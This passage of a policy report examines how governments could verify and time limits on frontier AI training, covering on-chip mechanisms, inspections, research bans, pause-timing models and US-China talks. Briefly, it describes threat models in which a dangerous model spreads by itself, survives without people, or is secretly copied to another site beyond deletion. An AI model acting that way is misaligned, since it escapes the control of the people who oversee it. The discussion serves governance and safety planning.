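| Speculative | Training runs that need cryptographic approval from several governments |

The tools a treaty would need most are mainly in the third group. Mechanisms inside the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to spread through the world's stock of chips. If work began at the end of 2026, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then, the few allied countries that control advanced chipmaking may no longer be able to impose them, since the same paper estimates that those countries could lose that control between 2032 and 2036. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts have Automated Coder arriving by the end of 2030.

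Equipment outside the chip could arrive much sooner. Harack, Trager and colleagues wrote in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that several months of concentrated effort might be enough to design, build and install some of it. Scher and Thiergart expected that engineers could develop and test one kind of secure add-on for existing chips in less than two years. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, and think a cheat could probably get around all the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on a long list of open problems. They call for trials in which experts try to defeat each device.

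### Checking a ban on research

Restrictions on research are the hardest limits to verify, because the forbidden activity may need only a few people and a few chips. According to an analysis that Scher cites, around half of the new methods used in the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less than the equivalent of eight H100 chips to develop. No known technique could reliably find every cluster of that size.

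Scher lists 28 possible measures: eight to detect secret projects, twelve for organisations that have declared themselves, five to check what declared chips are doing, and three to stop dangerous models and knowledge from spreading. Whistleblower schemes, interviews and ordinary intelligence work could start quickly, but most checks on chip use need more development.

Scher expects whistleblowers and spies to help most in detecting secret projects. The American financial regulator's whistleblower programme has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, and an AI agreement could also offer asylum to informants and their families. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a less encouraging precedent. Its members may demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, and that state may not refuse, but no country has ever used this right.

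In declared organisations, an AI system could read all new code and experiment records and report only apparent violations, which would protect other secrets. Both sides would have to trust that system, and inspectors would need some assurance that it had seen everything. Scher also sees particular value in examining the code of large training runs for unfamiliar methods. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail at larger scale, so a secret group would eventually want a big cluster to test them. If inspectors watched all the big clusters, the group would have to risk discovery or skip the test.

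Limits become harder to check and enforce as AI takes over the research. A project run mainly by AI systems has few employees who could inform on it, and someone can secretly copy those systems to another site. But closely monitoring an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring a scientist.

Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut total effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. A government could use some of the measures, such as monitoring researchers' computers and approving their papers before publication, against its critics.

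### Whether inspectors are enough

AI Frontiers argues that the US and China could already verify a slowdown if they wanted one. Harack and colleagues concluded in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules about computing in data centres, but would be able to after five years of serious effort. Harack and colleagues consider human inspectors useful and quick to organise, but too unreliable to support an agreement alone.

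Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about secrecy. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover it. Whole-Lab Inspection is designed for commercial AI companies. Either government seems very unlikely to let the other's inspectors read its intelligence services' files, so an agreement covering those services would need hardware that can prove compliance without revealing the work. If the agreement left them out, each side would suspect the other of moving its forbidden projects there.

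Scher and Thiergart observe that physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. A country that wants to wait for better devices is therefore choosing secrecy over an early agreement, which may be reasonable but isn't technically necessary.

The hardware does not have to be unbreakable. A state with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the protections on a single chip, but doing so for thousands would be extremely expensive. A greater concern in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is a hidden flaw added at the design stage or in the factory, because every chip in the series would have it. The paper recommends aiming for devices that show clear signs of tampering, as nuclear inspectors do, so that a state that cheats on a large scale runs a high risk of being caught.

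A government that limits only its own companies has a much easier task. It can compel access by law, punish people who lie to its auditors, and keep what they learn inside the country. Embedded evaluators and job records would probably be enough to enforce a pause on research or a fairly generous cap. They would be less convincing for a 5% research allowance, where small errors in the accounts matter. Between rival governments, sales records and inspectors could support a cap high enough that breaking it takes tens of thousands of chips. A ban at 10^24 FLOP with restrictions on research depends on finding sites of a few hundred chips or fewer, and inspectors and secure hardware can't be used to check an undeclared site until someone finds it.

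Detecting a violation also has to lead to a response. A cloud provider can cut off a customer within minutes. Against another state, AI Frontiers suggests export controls or, if necessary, sabotage of its chip supply or training runs. Either response could start the kind of conflict the agreement was meant to prevent.

Chips with an off-switch would be a less violent option. They would need a new digital licence at regular intervals, and in one design a chip without a valid licence would slow to 1% of its normal speed. The objection is mainly political, since the countries that make the chips, above all the United States, could shut down computing anywhere in the world. Several governments could control the switch jointly, but nobody has worked out the details. Only new chips would have the switch, not the millions already in use.

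## When to tighten, and whether to do it alone

Even a limit that inspectors can check may come at the wrong time. A government that acts too early may use up public patience on a delay that teaches researchers little, but if it waits too long, the models or methods it wanted to limit may already be beyond its control. The government also has to decide whether to start before its main rival agrees to do the same.

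### Why a short early pause can gain nothing

As Calero argues, a six-month pause today would delay the critical window, when researchers can best prepare for a dangerous ability, without lengthening it. Pausing at other times can do better or worse, as a simple capability curve shows. Suppose capability rises by one point a month and the window runs from 24 points to 36. Without limits, researchers would get 12 months in the window.

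The curve also gets steeper for a while after a pause because of overhang, the improvements in chips and algorithms that build up unused. Calero adds that these improvements make the next large run more profitable, so investors will put more money into it. If a company's compute grows fourfold each year while the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds, its effective computing power grows twelvefold a year. It would then have about 3.5 times as much at the end of a six-month pause as at the start.

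The table assumes that, after a pause, progress runs 25% faster than normal until the company has regained half the lost ground.

| Plan | Window opens | Window closes | Months inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | Month 24 | Month 36 | 12 |
| Six-month pause starting now | Month 27 | Month 39 | 12 |
| Six-month pause from month 18 | Month 29 | Month 39 | 10 |
| Six-month pause from month 30 | Month 24 | Month 41 | 17 |
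| Half speed from month 18 until the window closes | Month 30 | Month 54 | 24 |

A pause just before the window does worst, because the burst of faster progress that follows the pause falls inside the window. A pause in the middle works well only if the government knows when the middle is. If the window opened a year later than officials expected, the pause from month 30 would end just before the window opened and shorten it to about 10 months. A long slowdown is less sensitive to mistakes in timing.

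A long slowdown also builds up an overhang, though a smaller one than a pause of the same length. As the overhang grows, more companies and countries can afford to reach the forbidden level, and a cheat has more to gain. Calero sees two ways this pressure might ease, but is not confident about either. Companies that can use less compute may buy fewer chips, which could slow chip improvement because chipmakers improve their products partly by making them in volume. Alternatively, a cap could rise slowly until training runs reached their physical limits.

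Extra time in the window also has drawbacks. Each month, thieves have another chance to steal a model that is nearly dangerous. Researchers may also learn all they can at one level of capability, and the government would then have to let models improve a little before slowing progress again.

### What waiting can make impossible

*The Closing Window*, which Peter Barnett of MIRI published in August 2026, is about the opposite mistake. Barnett asks whether governments that decided to restrain AI some years from now would still be able to. The paper lists 15 developments that could prevent it, in four groups, and rates how hard each would be to reverse:

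| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Methods for defeating chip monitoring |
| Training thresholds | Better algorithms; new methods, including heavier use of inference | Training across many sites; failed restrictions on research | |
| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can survive without people | | |
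| Politics | | Dependence on AI; a less favourable balance of power | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

All three developments involving dangerous models are in the first column because nobody can prove that a model is gone. Ordinary training puts copies on many chips and saves more copies along the way. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. A company might delete every copy and still be unable to convince a rival government that it had. For a dangerous model that could spread by itself, Barnett cites a RAND study of extreme countermeasures, such as disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses or shutting down the internet, but even these might fail.

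The developments also reinforce one another. Untracked chips matter more as algorithms improve, and many of the other developments make governments less willing to admit foreign inspectors. Nobody can say in advance how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do once a company trains it. Barnett therefore advises governments to act early instead of waiting for a clear signal.

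The ratings are one researcher's judgement. An irreversible development need not end a government's control by itself. For example, nobody can undo past algorithmic progress, but a regulator can still lower a threshold. Barnett defines dangerous models broadly, including those that could greatly help build a directly harmful successor. After METR's findings at Anthropic, such a model arguably exists. If one does, governments already need to watch how companies use their models internally, as well as what they train.

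### Where the two arguments conflict

Barnett's immediate proposals are milder than the warning suggests. Governments would trace existing stocks of chips, steer small buyers towards cloud services, keep chipmaking concentrated in a few places, pay for monitoring technology and require companies to report their models' capabilities. None of these steps slows AI development much, so none creates a significant overhang, and Calero's case against an early pause does not apply to them. Calero also wants the legal and technical tools ready in advance.

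Calero and Barnett begin to disagree when governments move from monitoring computing power to limiting it. Calero wants to adjust the limits as evidence arrives, and points out that an early pause would prevent some of that evidence. Barnett replies, in effect, that the decisive evidence may be a model that no one can reliably delete. They also disagree about how to respond to a large overhang. Calero thinks that restricting chip factories or academic research would be extremely costly, while Barnett thinks a long restraint would need some limits on research.

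A gradual start could address many of these concerns. Suppose a cap let the compute for the largest training runs double each year instead of quadrupling. If algorithmic progress continued at the same rate, effective compute would grow sixfold a year instead of twelvefold. A 144-fold gain would then take about two years and nine months instead of two years. Researchers would keep seeing new models, and officials would learn to run the system before they needed to tighten it. The AI Futures Project suggests a similar trial, in which companies would reserve 5% to 20% of their compute for safety research.

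But a slowly rising cap only postpones the developments in Barnett's first column. To prevent them, the government would need a few firm stops within the gradual regime. For example, it might require approval before a company trained a model that evaluators expected to automate most AI research, or before anyone published the weights of a model that had failed a test for dangerous capabilities. The evaluators would sometimes be wrong, and the stops would do the most harm in those cases.

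### How far ahead the United States is

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at roughly four to eight months. It estimates that China would need longer than that, about a year, to catch up if American companies halted, because much Chinese progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. A halt would cut off the supply of new models and algorithms. MIRI estimates that China would catch up in about six months, which implies that losing this supply would slow China only a little.

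The group also doubts that speed protects the US lead. American companies cannot yet keep their models safe from a determined foreign state, so China could steal a superhuman model soon after an American company built it. If companies slowed down and used the time to improve security, the US might have a larger lead when it mattered most.

Other measures of the gap vary widely because they measure different things. The Arena ratings rank models by which answers people prefer. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in these ratings, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index. If the American model's rating was about 1,500, its lead was about 40 points, and people would prefer its answer about 56% of the time. But the ratings cover only models that the public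 can try, and people's preferences between answers are weak evidence of which model would be better at AI research.

Hardware gives the opposite impression. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China's efforts to build its own AI chips were "probably many years behind", according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The US government has an interest in presenting its chip controls as a success, and Bessent was explaining why Chinese companies had ordered so few H200s. Weak demand could also mean that those companies find domestic chips good enough. During an American halt, though, China would have to rely more on its own research and hardware, so the quality of its chips would matter more than how its current chatbots compare.

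### Why a paused leader stays ahead for longer than its lead

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explain how a six-month lead could last a year. In the model, a follower progresses through its own research and through diffusion, meaning everything it learns or copies from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so the follower gains less from it as the gap narrows.

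Suppose the follower is 60 points behind and gains 10 points a month, 8 from diffusion and 2 from its own research. As long as the leader also gains 10 points a month, the follower stays six months behind. If the leader halts, the follower at first keeps gaining 10 points a month. Once the gap has halved, diffusion brings only 4 points, and near the end it brings almost none. The time to catch up is

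T = ln(1 + 8/2) / (8/60) ≈ 12 months.

If diffusion supplied only half of the follower's progress, the same six-month lead would last just over eight months.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, takes the 12 months from the AI Futures Project's estimate and works backwards, so the calculation does not confirm that estimate. In the full version of the model, diffusion has to supply 81% of the follower's initial progress to produce the 12 months, and nobody has measured the real share. The model is more useful for comparing policies. Halving the rate of diffusion gives the leader 2.9 extra months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity gives it 1.3. Protecting algorithms and weights from theft might therefore gain more time than tighter chip controls, although Gan does not estimate what either would cost.

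### Why the time to answer cheating shrinks

Gan then supposes that both countries agree to pause. The gap between their models stays the same, but each country keeps installing chips, doubling its compute every six months. A follower that cheats at the start needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it starts cheating after a year, it has more chips and needs only 8.6 months, and after two years it needs 5.7 months. The leader has to discover the cheating and resume its own development within that time.

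Whether the agreement holds depends on what monitoring costs. In Gan's example each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from a pause that both keep, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1.0 from an open race, which is also what it gets if the other side catches it in time. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time, p, satisfies

3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p = 2.5,

which gives p ≈ 32%. As the available time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the same chance, and this costs more. Eventually monitoring would cost each country more than the 1.5 points it gains by cooperating instead of racing. In the main example this happens after 18.9 months.

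| Case | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

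Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, so both countries have more to lose by breaking it. The 31.8-month figure differs in meaning from the others. Gan assumes a 36-month pause, and after month 31.8 the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating country could catch up.

The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration and on a fixed 12-month period for the follower to respond to cheating by the leader. If that period also shrank as compute grew, cooperation might hold only until month 12.4. Gan also treats the follower passing the frozen leader as a decisive defeat, although in the model's figures the leader would still reach the most advanced AI first after restarting.

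Changing the assumed danger alters the result even more. Gan's examples borrow the AI Futures Project's illustrative 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. If governments used the much higher risks that follow from that figure, a new race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat, so its threat to restart the race would not be credible for the first six months. Cooperation could then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

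A 32% chance of detection is also low. It may deter a government that calculates the way governments do in Gan's analysis, but a cheat would still go undetected about two times in three, and few leaders would risk their country's security on those odds.

Gan's dates are less robust than the general point that an unchanged gap between two countries' models can hide a growing ability to break out. Compute growth is one of the two inputs that most affect those dates, so an agreement that also limited new chips would gain time. The MIRI agreement, which lets countries keep adding monitored chips, would depend more on its inspectors.

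### Starting at home or by treaty

In the AI Futures Project's main scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the treaty comes first. As Gan summarises it, the US and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips, companies train models only in audited clusters, and researchers work in the open.

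A five-year pause would last almost twice as long as the one in Gan's example. The group recognised that so much unused compute could make progress extremely fast if the agreement collapsed. It therefore proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", a deterrent modelled on the threat of nuclear retaliation. The group considers this less important for a domestic slowdown, which would be much shorter.

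By August it thought that starting with limits at home might be more realistic. Only one government has to agree, China might follow, and auditors would gain experience that a later treaty could use. If China instead came close to overtaking it, the US could speed up again. But a treaty might gain years or even decades, while limits at home might gain a year at most. Without preparation, a treaty could also be much more disruptive, because each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips.

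Gan's model gives some support to both routes. Every row of the table except the last shows the chance of a catastrophe when the follower keeps racing. The first column of figures applies if the danger ends when one country completes the transition to AI that surpasses human scientists, and the second applies if it lasts until both countries have done so.

| Policy | Ends with the first country | Lasts until both finish |
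|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader caps its monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| Leader uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Leader uses 5% of compute for capabilities and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and continues safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months and continue safety research | 7% | 79% |

The cap on risk, the AI Futures Project's ideal, does worst here. It slows the leader mostly in the late stages, so the follower catches up and two very dangerous programmes run at the same time. The group would relax the cap if China accelerated, but Gan's version keeps it fixed. A lone pause does well in the first column, but the leader loses its lead if the pause lasts longer than 12 months. The second column is a reason not to rely on any of these numbers. If the first country to finish cannot protect the world from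 the other's AI, even a two-year joint pause leaves most of the risk unless the follower also improves its safety work.

American politicians disagree about how China would react to a US pause. Representative Greg Casar argued in September that a domestic pause would show the US was serious about a treaty and would slow Chinese companies that train on American models, MeriTalk reported. Representative Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee responsible for much technology law, called it "extremely naive and extremely dangerous" to expect China to copy American restraint. His objection is strong against a long pause by the US alone but weaker against a short one, which relies on the existing US lead rather than Chinese goodwill.

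China objects to treaty terms that preserve an American advantage, but in Gan's model an agreement is harder to keep when the two sides are more equal. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the US gave up its chip controls to get a treaty, it would need much better inspections in return.

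### The state of the talks

The two governments have begun to talk about AI, but neither has publicly proposed a limit on compute. In September they established a regular dialogue and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, according to the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first session, and UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the second. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

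When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

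The next day Trump told reporters that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". He gave no details or timetable, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). This was a change from September, when he had rejected new guardrails, though he had also told the summit in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". At the press conference he also said, "Whoever wins SI wins", using his term for AI. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist, told Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that the US seemed to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

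China's foreign and commerce ministries have meanwhile objected to the November rule on renting advanced chips abroad. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They could take the modest step Barnett suggests, in which the two countries tell each other where their major AI data centres are. Inspectors would need that information under any later treaty, and neither country would have to slow down to provide it.
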